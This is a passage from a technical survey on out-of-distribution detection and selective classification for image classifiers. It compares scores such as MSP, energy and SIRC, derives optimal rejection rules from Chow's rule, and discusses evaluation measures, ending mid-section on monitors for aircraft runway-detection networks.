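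Guérin and colleagues tested whether methods that detect OOD inputs well also catch wrong predictions of every kind. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with three sets of new classes, three covariate shifts and three adversarial attacks. Testing each pairing on two networks gave 54 scenarios.

They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels to reject every OOD input and accept every ID one. In the median new-class scenario, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's wrong predictions. It missed a larger share under covariate shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

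The 7% figure for new classes depends on the classifier's accuracy and the mix of inputs, because the only errors a perfect OOD detector misses are misclassified ID inputs. If the test has equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, a classifier with 92.5% accuracy makes 75 ID errors for every 1,000 OOD inputs, so the detector misses 75 of 1,075 wrong predictions, or 7%. With ten ID inputs for every OOD input, it would miss 43%. Most systems probably receive familiar inputs far more often than new classes, so at this accuracy the share missed in practice is probably higher than 7%.

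They then compared six real detectors: MSP, energy, ReAct with MSP, ReAct with energy, Mahalanobis, and Outside-the-Box. Outside-the-Box draws a box around the features of each class's training images and rejects inputs that fall outside. For each pair of detectors, they used a statistical test to check whether one was reliably better across all 54 scenarios.

Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of wrong predictions, but it had no clear lead at catching OOD inputs. The benefit of adding ReAct was also clearer for catching wrong predictions than for catching OOD inputs. The ReAct result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that ReAct was bad at catching errors, but Guérin and colleagues' wrong predictions include those on new classes, altered images and attacks.

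For the same reason, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misclassified ID inputs. Changing the criterion also means accepting altered images that the classifier gets right. In addition, they gave each detector that needs a threshold the one with the best F1 score, which nobody could know before deployment. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of criterion can reorder detectors on small images as well as on ImageNet.

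Misclassified images also matter when fitting a detector. A ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. Many of these had features far from the rest of their class, and a single such image can greatly enlarge a box that Outside-the-Box draws around the class's features. Removing misclassified training images before drawing the boxes raised the average share of wrong predictions the detector caught from 75% to 77%.

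The gain was small but consistent. About 68% of the rejected predictions were wrong either way, although there was a slight but statistically significant drop. Guérin and colleagues tested this only with Outside-the-Box, which is unusually sensitive to outliers, so other detectors may gain less.

### Shifted pictures of known classes

Averly and Chao also tested whether detectors accept covariate-shifted images that the classifier labels correctly and reject those it misclassifies. They applied the correct-only threshold to newly collected ImageNet-style photos, sketches, renditions such as cartoons and sculptures, and photos chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong.

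The next table gives the shares of correct and wrong predictions that each score accepted on the standard ResNet-50, and the F1 score. The classifier correctly labels 24.1% of the sketches and 36.2% of the renditions.

| Score | Sketches, correct | Sketches, wrong | Sketches, F1 | Renditions, correct | Renditions, wrong | Renditions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.1% | 34.1% | 55.7% | 85.8% | 34.2% | 69.8% |
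| Maximum logit | 73.2% | 24.6% | 58.4% | 51.0% | 5.0% | 63.8% |
| Energy | 72.4% | 25.9% | 57.0% | 46.4% | 4.2% | 60.4% |
| ViM | 63.5% | 17.8% | 57.8% | 47.5% | 4.2% | 61.4% |
| GradNorm | 84.3% | 51.8% | 48.5% | 86.0% | 64.1% | 57.5% |

MSP has the best F1 on renditions, and maximum logit has the best on sketches. On the new photos, MSP has the highest F1, at 86.6%, and GradNorm has the lowest, at 82.5%. The classifier labels 72.4% of the new photos correctly, so accepting all of them would give an F1 of 84.0%. By this measure, MSP is only a little better than no detector, and ViM and GradNorm are slightly worse.

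Across six classifiers and four datasets, MSP has the best F1 in 16 of 23 comparisons. The 24th comparison is meaningless because the standard ResNet-50 gets none of the deliberately difficult photos right. On sketches, maximum logit has the best F1 for four of the six classifiers.

The threshold transfers poorly to other data for every score. It accepts 95% of correct ID predictions, but with MSP it accepts only 80% of correctly classified sketches, and with maximum logit it rejects nearly half of the correctly classified renditions. The results are even worse for some classifiers. With energy, the threshold accepts only 12% of correctly classified renditions on the robust ResNet-50, and it accepts 99% of misclassified sketches on the CLIP version.

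F1 also obscures the tradeoff between accepting more correct predictions and accepting fewer wrong ones. Of 1,000 renditions, MSP accepts about 311 correct and 218 wrong predictions, so 41% of what it accepts is wrong. Maximum logit accepts about 185 correct and 32 wrong predictions, so only 15% is wrong. A cautious user might prefer maximum logit despite its lower F1. MSP might do as well with a higher threshold, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

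FD-Shifts gives more support to MSP on shifted inputs. It reports AURC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold and is better when lower. On unfamiliar sub-classes in BREEDS, the convolutional network's AURC is 175 with MSP and 188 with maximum logit, and the transformer's is 105 with MSP and 159 with Mahalanobis. MSP also has the lower AURC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with 289 against 312 for the convolutional network and 69 against 83 for the transformer.

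Improvements on ordinary images don't always carry over to shifted ones. On CAMELYON, Monte Carlo dropout lowers the transformer's AURC from 0.09 to 0.05 on ordinary images but raises it from 62.5 to 304 on shifted ones.

### How training changes the result

Krumpl and colleagues found that, among their 56 versions of ResNet-50, more accurate classifiers had better detectors only up to a point. Higher accuracy might help detection because the classifier makes fewer errors and presumably has better features. The table gives averages over 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets under the usual all-ID criterion.

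| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| Standard | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 58.9% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it, but reduces its accuracy somewhat. AugMix blends several altered versions of one picture, while MixUp blends two different pictures and their labels. TorchVision 2 is a training recipe that combines MixUp, CutMix and several other techniques. More accurate networks tend to have better OOD detection up to the standard network's accuracy, above which the relation is weakly negative.

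Accuracy doesn't seem to cause the decline, because AugMix and MixUp give almost the same accuracy but differ by more than 5 points in AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues trace the problem to the features. MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 make them smaller and less varied, so the largest logits of ID and OOD images overlap more. With iNaturalist as the OOD data, FPR95 for maximum logit rises from 31% on the standard network to 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with TorchVision 2. For ReAct, which depends on unusually large features, it rises from 17% on the standard network to 89% with TorchVision 2. KNN and GRAM are less affected.

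The choice of detector alone explains only 7% of the variation in AUROC in this study, and the network alone explains 10%. The combination of the two explains another 21%, so the ranking of detectors on one network is weak evidence of their ranking on another. Averly and Chao's rankings cover only six networks, so they may not hold for others either.

Training can also weaken the tendency of errors to score lower than correct predictions. With MixUp and CutMix training, detectors separate OOD images from errors almost as well as from correct predictions. This suggests that the choice between the two criteria would matter much less for those networks.

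However, this doesn't necessarily happen whenever a recipe includes these techniques. Averly and Chao's robust ResNet-50 has the same accuracy as TorchVision 2 and may well be the same network. At the correct-only threshold, MSP accepted only two thirds of the robust ResNet-50's errors, so it still distinguished many of them from correct predictions.

Label smoothing is another common technique that makes errors harder to catch, and its effect is better understood. Normally the training target gives the true class a probability of 1. Label smoothing spreads a share $\alpha$ of this probability evenly over all classes. With three pet classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for a beagle photo becomes 0.933 for "beagle" and 0.033 for each cat breed.

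Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, studied a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a third network that labels each pixel of street scenes. They trained versions of each network that differed only in the smoothing strength $\alpha$. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy, but it made MSP worse at ranking errors below correct predictions, and more smoothing did more harm. To keep errors to at most 1% of accepted ImageNet predictions, the networks trained with label smoothing had to reject almost all inputs.

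This is surprising at first, since smoothing lowers the target probability for every image in the same way. The explanation lies in how it changes the training gradient. Compared with ordinary training, it pushes the largest logit down in proportion to

$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{C},$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true chance that the prediction is wrong and $C$ is the number of classes. Suppose two predictions have the same MSP, but one has a 10% chance of being wrong and the other 70%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.090 for the safer prediction and 0.030 for the riskier one. Smoothing thus lowers the confidence of predictions that deserve it by more than that of predictions that don't.

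Smoothing does more damage on unfamiliar-looking pictures. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photos with about 51,000 sketches and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest MSP. Of the 9,088 accepted predictions, 168 were wrong without smoothing, 470 with $\alpha = 0.1$, and 905 with $\alpha = 0.3$. Most of the additional errors came from sketches, and the error rate among accepted sketches rose from 6.4% to 27.4%.

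A correction after training can undo much of this. It divides the largest logit by a measure of the logits' overall size and uses the result as the score. In a network trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions tend to have larger logits than correct ones with the same MSP, so the division lowers their scores more. The correction makes little difference to networks trained without smoothing, because their logits don't carry this extra information.

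These results suggest that maximum logit should also suffer under label smoothing, since it gives higher scores to the larger logits that accompany errors. The evidence from the robust ResNet-50 is mixed. TorchVision 2 includes label smoothing, and energy accepted 94% of that classifier's errors at the correct-only threshold, but maximum logit accepted only 72%, about the same as on the standard network. Xia and colleagues' main experiments don't include new classes, so they don't test whether smoothing also changes the ranking of scores on OOD inputs.

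## The best rule when both errors and OOD inputs must be rejected

In these comparisons, MSP usually detects errors best, while scores that use the features often do better on OOD inputs that look strange. This is a reason to combine the two kinds of information when a detector has to reject both errors and OOD inputs. The best way to combine them depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### From Chow's rule to a rule with two terms

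Suppose first that every input is ID. Let $e(x)$ be the chance that the classifier is wrong about input $x$, let $c_{\text{err}}$ be the cost of accepting a wrong prediction, and let $c_{\text{rej}}$ be the cost of a rejection. Accepting $x$ costs $c_{\text{err}}\,e(x)$ on average, so rejecting it is cheaper when

$$e(x) > \frac{c_{\text{rej}}}{c_{\text{err}}}.$$

This is Chow's rule, which C. Chow published in 1970. If naming the wrong breed has a loss of 1 and asking a person has a loss of 0.5, the system should reject any picture with more than a 50% chance of error. When the class probabilities are accurate, $e(x)$ is one minus the MSP, so the rule is a threshold on the MSP.

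Now let a share $\pi$ of the inputs be OOD, and let accepting one of them cost $c_{\text{ood}}$. The densities $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ measure how common inputs like $x$ are among ID and OOD inputs. Rejecting an OOD input is the right decision, so $c_{\text{rej}}$ applies only to ID inputs. Accepting $x$ then contributes

$$(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,e(x)\,c_{\text{err}} + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,c_{\text{ood}}$$

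to the average cost, and rejecting it contributes $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,c_{\text{rej}}$. Dividing both by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule to reject when

$$c_{\text{err}}\,e(x) + c_{\text{ood}}\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > c_{\text{rej}}, \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a rule of this form is optimal, with the OOD share included in its constants. The classifier should still predict the most probable ID class, and the detector should reject any input that could never come from the ID distribution. If accepting OOD inputs carries no penalty, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If errors carry no penalty, it depends only on the density ratio $g(x)$. Penalizing every rejection, whether the input is ID or OOD, only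 lowers $c_{\text{ood}}$ by $c_{\text{rej}}$.

### A case where MSP alone fails

This example uses the same beagle, ambiguous cat and car as the first, with MSPs of 0.999, 0.55 and 0.91. It assumes that 10% of inputs are OOD, and assigns a loss of 1 to accepting an error or an OOD input and a loss of 0.5 to rejecting a pet. The density ratios in the table are invented.

| Picture | Chance of error if ID | Density ratio | Left side of the rule | Best decision |
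|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.002 | accept |
| Cat | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.46 | accept |
| Car | 0.09 | 50 | 5.6 | reject |

Chow's rule gives an MSP threshold of 0.5, which accepts all three pictures. Any threshold high enough to reject the car also rejects the cat, so no MSP threshold makes all three decisions correctly. The classifier did mislabel this cat, but the rule can use only the 45% chance. If rejecting a pet cost 0.4 instead, the best rule would reject both the cat and the car, and an MSP threshold of 0.95 would do the same.

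Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, even when the input may belong to none of them. For example, one photo might have a 90% chance of showing a beagle and a 10% chance of showing one of the two cat breeds. Another might have a 9% chance of showing a beagle, a 1% chance of showing one of the cats, and a 90% chance of showing something outside the known classes. A perfectly trained classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9 in both cases, because it has learned only how the known classes compare with one another.

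Narasimhan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed MSP threshold, there are class probabilities for which its decisions differ from the best ones. They call the best rule for unknown classes the "opposite" of MSP because they can write it as a rule that rejects an input when its highest class probability is *above* a limit. This name is a little misleading, because the limit changes from input to input and a high MSP is not in itself a reason to reject. The rule rejects an input when the unknown class is probable enough.

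The maximum logit and the gap between the two highest probabilities can also fail. For example, when two classes have bell-shaped distributions side by side on a line, the MSP is lowest midway between them and highest in the far tails, where training inputs are rarest.

These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how often MSP fails on real images. If the density ratio tends to rise with the chance of error, both terms of the rule rank inputs in much the same order, and MSP alone does well. This may be roughly true for OOD classes that resemble the training classes.

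### The best rule under each acceptance criterion

Few users can put a price on a rejection, so it is more common to limit how many inputs the detector rejects. Narasimhan and colleagues limit the share of all inputs, ID and OOD together. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, instead require the detector to accept at least a share $t$ of ID inputs. Subject to that, they minimize

$$(1-\alpha)\,R + \alpha\,\text{FPR},$$

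where $R$ is the error rate among accepted ID inputs, FPR is the share of OOD inputs accepted, and the user chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They prove that the best detector rejects inputs for which

$$e(x) + \frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)$$

is above a threshold. On a plot of $e$ against $g$, the boundary is a straight line. The result holds for any classifier, not only the best one, and it extends to cases where some errors are worse than others. If many inputs lie exactly on the boundary, the detector may have to accept some of them at random.

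The weight on $g$ doesn't depend on the OOD share. Franc and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the share is unknown and may change. However, the FPR is a rate, so a user who cares about the number of accepted OOD inputs should choose a larger $\alpha$ when such inputs become more common. That user's choice of $\alpha$ therefore depends on the share.

Their constraint covers all ID inputs, as the all-ID criterion does. The same reasoning gives the best rule when the constraint covers only correctly classified ID inputs.

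| Mistakes that count | Constraint | Reject when this is high |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted OOD inputs | 95% of all ID inputs pass | $g(x)$ |
| Accepted OOD inputs | 95% of correct ID inputs pass | $g(x)/(1-e(x))$ |
| Accepted errors and OOD inputs | either | $e(x) + w\,g(x)$ |

The weight $w$ depends on the costs and the constraint. The middle row is the correct-only criterion, which leaves misclassified inputs out of the test. The best rule there still uses the probability of error, because rejecting an ambiguous image is less likely to discard a correct prediction. A score that ranked inputs perfectly by density ratio would therefore be the best possible in the usual test, but not under this criterion.

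### Why ID data alone can't settle the rule

The chance of error depends only on ID data, so a classifier can learn it from labelled examples. The density ratio also depends on the OOD inputs, so labelled ID examples are not enough to learn it. Franc and colleagues prove that no method can solve this problem in general.

They call a set of classifier-detector pairs learnable if some algorithm, given enough labelled ID examples, almost always returns a pair that is nearly as good as the best in the set and nearly meets the acceptance target. The user can make "nearly" and "almost always" as strict as they like, and one sample size must be enough for every ID and every OOD distribution. Their theorem is that no set with two or more different detectors is learnable in this sense.

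For example, suppose two clinics use the same pet classifier, and the stray inputs are photos of cars at one and photos of foxes at the other. The best detector may differ between the clinics, but the training photos are the same. An algorithm given only those pet photos, however many there are, has no basis for building a different detector for each clinic.

Franc and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for an efficient algorithm that uses only ID data and assumes nothing about the distributions. Scores such as ViM can still work in practice, but they rely on assumptions about OOD inputs. ViM assumes that the features of OOD inputs tend to fall outside the subspace where training features lie. This is true for many datasets, but it can't be tested with ID data.

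### Two ways to estimate the density ratio

The simpler way, used by Narasimhan and colleagues, is to take an OOD score computed from ID data, treat it as if it were $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$, and put it into the optimal rule along with the MSP. They prove that the resulting rule's expected loss is close to optimal if both estimates are accurate. But there is no particular reason to expect a score such as the total size of the features to estimate the ratio accurately. It might rank inputs well and still have the wrong scale, which matters when the rule adds it to a probability.

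The other way uses a second set of inputs that nobody has labelled, such as the pictures a deployed system receives. These are a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. A network can learn to tell the mixture from the ID training set, which gives an estimate of $p_{\text{mix}}/p_{\text{in}}$. If a share $m$ of the mixture is ID, then

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1-m}\left(\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} - m\right).$$

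Narasimhan and colleagues estimate $m$ by averaging $p_{\text{mix}}/p_{\text{in}}$ over inputs that are certainly ID, where the ratio should equal $m$. In practice, they use a random sample of ID images.

Suppose 90% of the mixture is ID. A picture with a $p_{\text{mix}}/p_{\text{in}}$ of 2.9 then has a density ratio of 20. For a clearly familiar picture, the network should estimate $p_{\text{mix}}/p_{\text{in}}$ as 0.9, which gives a density ratio of 0. If it estimates 1.0 instead, the density ratio is 1. The formula therefore magnifies small errors when OOD inputs are rare.

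Franc and colleagues use the same kind of data in a method called POSCOD. They fit a logistic regression to the classifier's features to predict whether a picture comes from the ID set or the mixture. Ordinary logistic regression can give a probability close to 1 that a picture comes from the ID set. That is wrong here, because even a perfect beagle photo might come from the mixture. If the two sets are equally large and half of the mixture is OOD, the probability should never exceed two thirds. POSCOD therefore adds a constant $a$ to the usual formula,

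$$P(\text{ID set} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + |a| + e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x)}},$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the features (with a 1 appended) and $\theta$ for the fitted weights. The fitted value of $a$ also reveals the OOD share of the mixture. The formula is exact if the features of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions that differ only in their means.

A mixture is more useful when its OOD inputs resemble the ones that come later. Narasimhan and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with a mixture that contained random images from the internet. When the OOD test images were house numbers, their ID-only rule did better than their mixture-based rule (an AURC of 0.204 versus 0.289), and both did better than MSP (0.318). These AURCs weight an accepted OOD input three times as heavily as an accepted error. When the mixture contained OOD images from the same dataset as the test, the mixture-based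 rule was usually the best method, even though only 10% of the mixture was OOD.

### SIRC, a cautious combination

Xia and Bouganis had proposed a different combination before either optimality proof. Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) starts from a score $S_1$ that is good at finding errors, such as the MSP, and adjusts it with a score $S_2$ that is low for OOD inputs but doesn't distinguish errors from correct predictions. With the MSP as $S_1$, the formula is

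$$S_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = -\big(1 - \text{MSP}(x)\big)\Big(1 + e^{-b\,(S_2(x) - a)}\Big).$$

The first factor is the estimated chance of error. The second is close to 1 for inputs with ordinary features and grows quickly when $S_2$ is unusually low. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ of ID data and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation, so SIRC needs no OOD data.

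Suppose the detector accepts an input if the product of the two factors exceeds 0.5. An input with an average $S_2$ then needs an MSP of at least 0.52. If its $S_2$ is three standard deviations below average, it needs 0.75, and at six it needs 0.98. On a plot with $S_1$ on the horizontal axis and $S_2$ on the vertical axis, this boundary is part of an S-shaped curve. It is almost vertical where $S_2$ is normal, so the detector effectively uses the MSP alone there. At lower $S_2$, the boundary bends towards higher MSPs.

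In the example, if the cat's $S_2$ is average, SIRC ranks the car below the cat only if the car's $S_2$ is at least 4.4 standard deviations below average. A weighted sum of the two scores could do this with a less extreme $S_2$, but it would also let $S_2$ affect the ranking of ordinary ID inputs, where it carries no information about errors.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on the ImageNet-200 networks described earlier, using either the total feature size or the negated ViM residual as $S_2$. The table gives the percentage of each group accepted with ResNet-50 when 95% of correct predictions are accepted.

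| Score | Errors | All OOD | Similar classes | Textures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1 | 43.3 | 59.7 | 36.6 | 56.8 |
| SIRC, feature size | 52.7 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 32.0 | 49.6 |
| SIRC, residual | 52.1 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 19.8 | 11.0 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 | 68.7 | 22.5 | 29.1 |

With the residual, SIRC accepts about as few OOD inputs as energy does, while accepting no more errors than MSP. Its AUROC for errors is less than 0.2 points below that of the score it starts from. Most of the improvement comes from textures, noise and other pictures with unusual features, and there is none on classes similar to the training classes.

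SIRC also does little harm when $S_2$ is useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual is worse than random guessing. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepts 45% of these frames, compared with 14% for energy alone. SIRC loses less than a point when it combines the residual with entropy.

### Why SIRC is suboptimal, and when it wins anyway

Franc and colleagues call SIRC suboptimal because it multiplies two terms instead of adding them, as the best rule does. If the classifier is certain of its prediction, the first factor in SIRC's product is zero, so the input gets the highest possible score however large the density ratio is, while the best rule can still reject it. Narasimhan and colleagues make the same point about the form of the rule.

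The proof assumes that the detector has the true chance of error and the true density ratio. To see what happens with estimates, Franc and colleagues compared rules on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50. The next table gives their main measure, the average of $(1-\alpha)R + \alpha\,\text{FPR}$ over all shares of ID inputs accepted, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Values are percentages, and lower is better. NINCO is a hand-checked set of near-OOD images. The learned ratio comes from POSCOD with a mixture that is half OOD.

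| Rule | SSB, hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.4 | 13.5 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| SIRC, MSP and GradNorm | 17.0 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Sum, MSP and ReAct | 17.9 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Learned ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| SIRC, MSP and learned ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Sum, MSP and learned ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The learned ratio alone does worse than MSP on three of the four datasets, but adding it to the estimated chance of error gives a figure less than half of MSP's on two of them and just over half on NINCO. This is good evidence for a rule with both terms.

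However, comparing POSCOD with the first three rows is unfair, because POSCOD learned from images in the same OOD dataset as the test images, while MSP, GradNorm and ReAct used no OOD images. When only 10% of the mixture was OOD, the sum scored 17.2 on the hard part of SSB, about the same as MSP, although it still scored 4.5 on iNaturalist. Without any OOD data, neither form of combination improves on MSP by more than half a point on the hard part of SSB.

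SIRC's poor results with the learned ratio are also partly due to its settings. Its default $a$ and $b$ suit scores that vary fairly regularly over ID inputs, which a density ratio may not do. Franc and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ratio learned from pure OOD data, before and after tuning the parameters on the test data. On the hard part of SSB, tuning improved SIRC from 13.2 to 6.6 and the sum from 6.1 to 5.9. After tuning, SIRC was slightly ahead on NINCO but still well behind on textures, at 7.5 against 4.2.

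When the density ratio is estimated poorly, the optimal form can do worse than MSP and SIRC. Narasimhan and colleagues tried it on an ImageNet classifier with feature size in place of the ratio, and it did worse than MSP on all eight OOD datasets. On photos of celebrities, its AURC was 0.337, compared with 0.241 for MSP and 0.248 for SIRC with the same feature score. With the residual instead, it beat MSP on five datasets, sometimes by a lot, but lost on three. SIRC with the residual beat MSP on seven and was nearly level on the eighth. They acknowledge that their rule depends on how well the ratio is estimated. Someone with no OOD data and no strong reason to trust a particular score would probably be safer with SIRC.

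### Two scores with two thresholds

Li and colleagues' detector accepts an input only if its OOD score and its confidence score each pass a separate threshold. This rule is easy to understand and doesn't require the two scores to share a scale. It isn't optimal, because it accepts inputs that barely pass both tests but rejects inputs that narrowly fail one and easily pass the other.

They propose two measures for such detectors, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that are accepted and correctly classified. Recall therefore can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC takes the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of ID coverage (the share of ID inputs accepted)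 and averages it over all levels.

Adding a second score can't make either measure worse, because one can always set the second threshold so low that it rejects nothing. This is true even of a random score, so a very small improvement means little.

Li and colleagues combined MSP with a range of OOD scores on the OpenOOD benchmarks. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and the transformer DeiT-B for ImageNet. The table shows some of their DS-AURCs, multiplied by 1,000.

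| Score added to MSP | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
| KNN | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |
| ViM | 198 | 321 | 232 | 82 |
| Mahalanobis | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| GRAM | 201 | 313 | 241 | 97 |

The best second score lowers the figure by 15% on CIFAR-100 and 21% on ImageNet for far OOD inputs. For near OOD inputs, the reductions in the table are at most 3% on CIFAR-100 and 6% on ImageNet. The best second score also raises DS-F1 on CIFAR-100 more for far inputs (from 57.0% to 59.2%) than for near ones (from 67.4% to 67.7%).

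GRAM is the best score to add on the far CIFAR-100 sets, even though its AURC when used alone, 549, is the highest of all the scores there. This makes sense if GRAM responds to unfamiliar inputs but not to errors, as Krumpl and colleagues' results suggested, because MSP can supply the missing information about errors. A ranking of single scores is therefore a poor guide to which score to add.

### How much of the gain depends on knowing the test set

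DS-F1 and DS-AURC both use the test labels to choose thresholds. Overfitting should be slight, because there are only two thresholds and thousands of images. A bigger concern is that the best pair of thresholds depends on which OOD inputs appear.

Li and colleagues checked this in one experiment. They chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, then tested the detector on CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. The table gives the F1 scores.

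| Score | Thresholds from validation | Best thresholds on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

With thresholds chosen beforehand, using both scores is still better than using either alone, but the advantage over MSP falls from 4.7 points to 1.6, and the advantage over ReAct falls from 1.6 to 1.1. So about two thirds of the apparent gain from adding ReAct to MSP depends on knowing the test set. Not knowing the best thresholds lowers the two-score detector's performance by 5.9 points, far more than the second score adds.

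This result comes from a single pair of scores and a deliberately difficult change from near to far OOD inputs, so the proportion may be quite different in other cases. Still, the DS-AURCs in the previous table are best read as upper limits on how much a second score can help.

Better training may help more than a second score, at least on near inputs. Li and colleagues also propose SURE+, a training recipe that mixes and distorts training images, favours solutions that still work well after small changes to the weights, and averages the weights during training. On CIFAR-100, it raises accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP alone, it lowers the near DS-AURC from 202 to 173, a larger reduction than any second score achieves with ordinary training. Part of this reduction comes from the classifier making fewer errors. On far inputs, SURE+ with MSP alone has a DS-AURC of 314, and adding KNN lowers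 it to 253.

### How costs and the share of OOD inputs change the winner

In the optimal rule, the cost of accepting an OOD input and the odds of meeting one appear only as a product. If one input in 200 is OOD instead of one in ten, the left side of the rule for the car falls from 5.6 to 0.34, and the best decision is to accept it. Pictures like the car are 50 times as common among OOD inputs as among pets, but OOD inputs are so rare that the picture is still more likely to be an odd photo of a pet. The best rule then accepts all three pictures, which an MSP threshold can also do. If OOD inputs stay this rare but accepting one costs four times as much as accepting an error, the left side for the car rises to 1.1, and an MSP threshold can no longer match the best rule.

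Narasimhan and colleagues varied both quantities in their CIFAR-100 tests. The next table gives AURCs with pictures of scenes as the OOD inputs. The "reject class" network learned an extra class from a mixture that was mostly random internet images. The last column shows results for their ID-only rule with feature size. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| OOD share | Cost of OOD relative to error | MSP | Reject class | Optimal form, feature size |
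|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.271 | 0.307 | 0.258 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.337 | 0.314 | 0.286 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.374 | 0.318 | 0.280 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.164 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.518 | 0.487 | 0.457 |

MSP beats the network with a reject class when the two mistakes are penalized equally or when only a quarter of the inputs are OOD, and loses in the other three rows. The network is better at detecting OOD inputs but worse at weighing them against errors, so it wins only when OOD inputs are common enough or mistakes on them are penalized heavily enough. The rule that combines both kinds of information is the best of the three in every row, although the feature score it uses did badly on ImageNet.

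The choice between SIRC and a sum can change in the same way. Franc and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on ImageNet with POSCOD's learned ratio. On NINCO, SIRC did slightly better than the sum at $\alpha = 0.1$, where errors carry most of the weight (8.1 against 8.3, lower is better). At $\alpha = 0.9$, the sum did much better, with 8.4 against 17.2 for SIRC.

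## Whether errors and unfamiliar inputs should share one label

Even when its rule has two terms, a detector that rejects both the car and the ambiguous cat gives them the same label, although the car belongs to no known class and the cat looks like two of them. Some researchers think this is right, because neither prediction is safe to use. Others want separate labels, such as "unfamiliar" for the car and "doubtful" for the cat.

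### The case for one label

Guérin and colleagues argue that a detector's purpose is to stop wrong predictions, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this goal. A stand-in makes sense when the real goal is hard to measure, but wrong predictions are easy to count with labelled test data. If a classifier names the wrong breed, knowing that the photo was ID doesn't help someone who acts on the prediction.

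Gradually brightened images are one piece of evidence for the claim that "in-distribution" (ID) has no sharp boundary. Another is the finding that new pictures almost never lie between the training pictures in a space with so many dimensions. A classifier therefore has to extrapolate even on ordinary test data, and strictly speaking only the training pictures are certain to be ID. Human judges can't settle where the boundary lies, because the pictures people find hard aren't necessarily the ones a network finds hard.

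One objection, which Guérin and colleagues partly accept, is that the boundary is clear for new classes, the main concern of OOD detection. A dinosaur, for example, is plainly not one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The boundary is harder to draw with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues point out that "frozen dessert" isn't really a new class, because ImageNet already has ice cream, and that many pictures of basins look just like pictures of lakesides. They spent 20 hours choosing 637 clearly new classes and another six hours checking the images. A usable boundary therefore exists only after someone has removed the ambiguous cases, which a deployed system still has to handle.

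The one-label view still has part of this problem. Checking whether a prediction is correct determines how to score a test picture, but someone has to decide which pictures belong in the test, including whether to use foxes and how many.

### How landing systems combine the two views

Research on aircraft landing systems shows how the two views can work together. Dario and colleagues built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in a picture taken during approach:

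- The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for which its engineers designed the system.
- The second rejects a picture if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training pictures.
- The third rejects a picture if the network's internal features fall outside boxes drawn around the features of correct detections.

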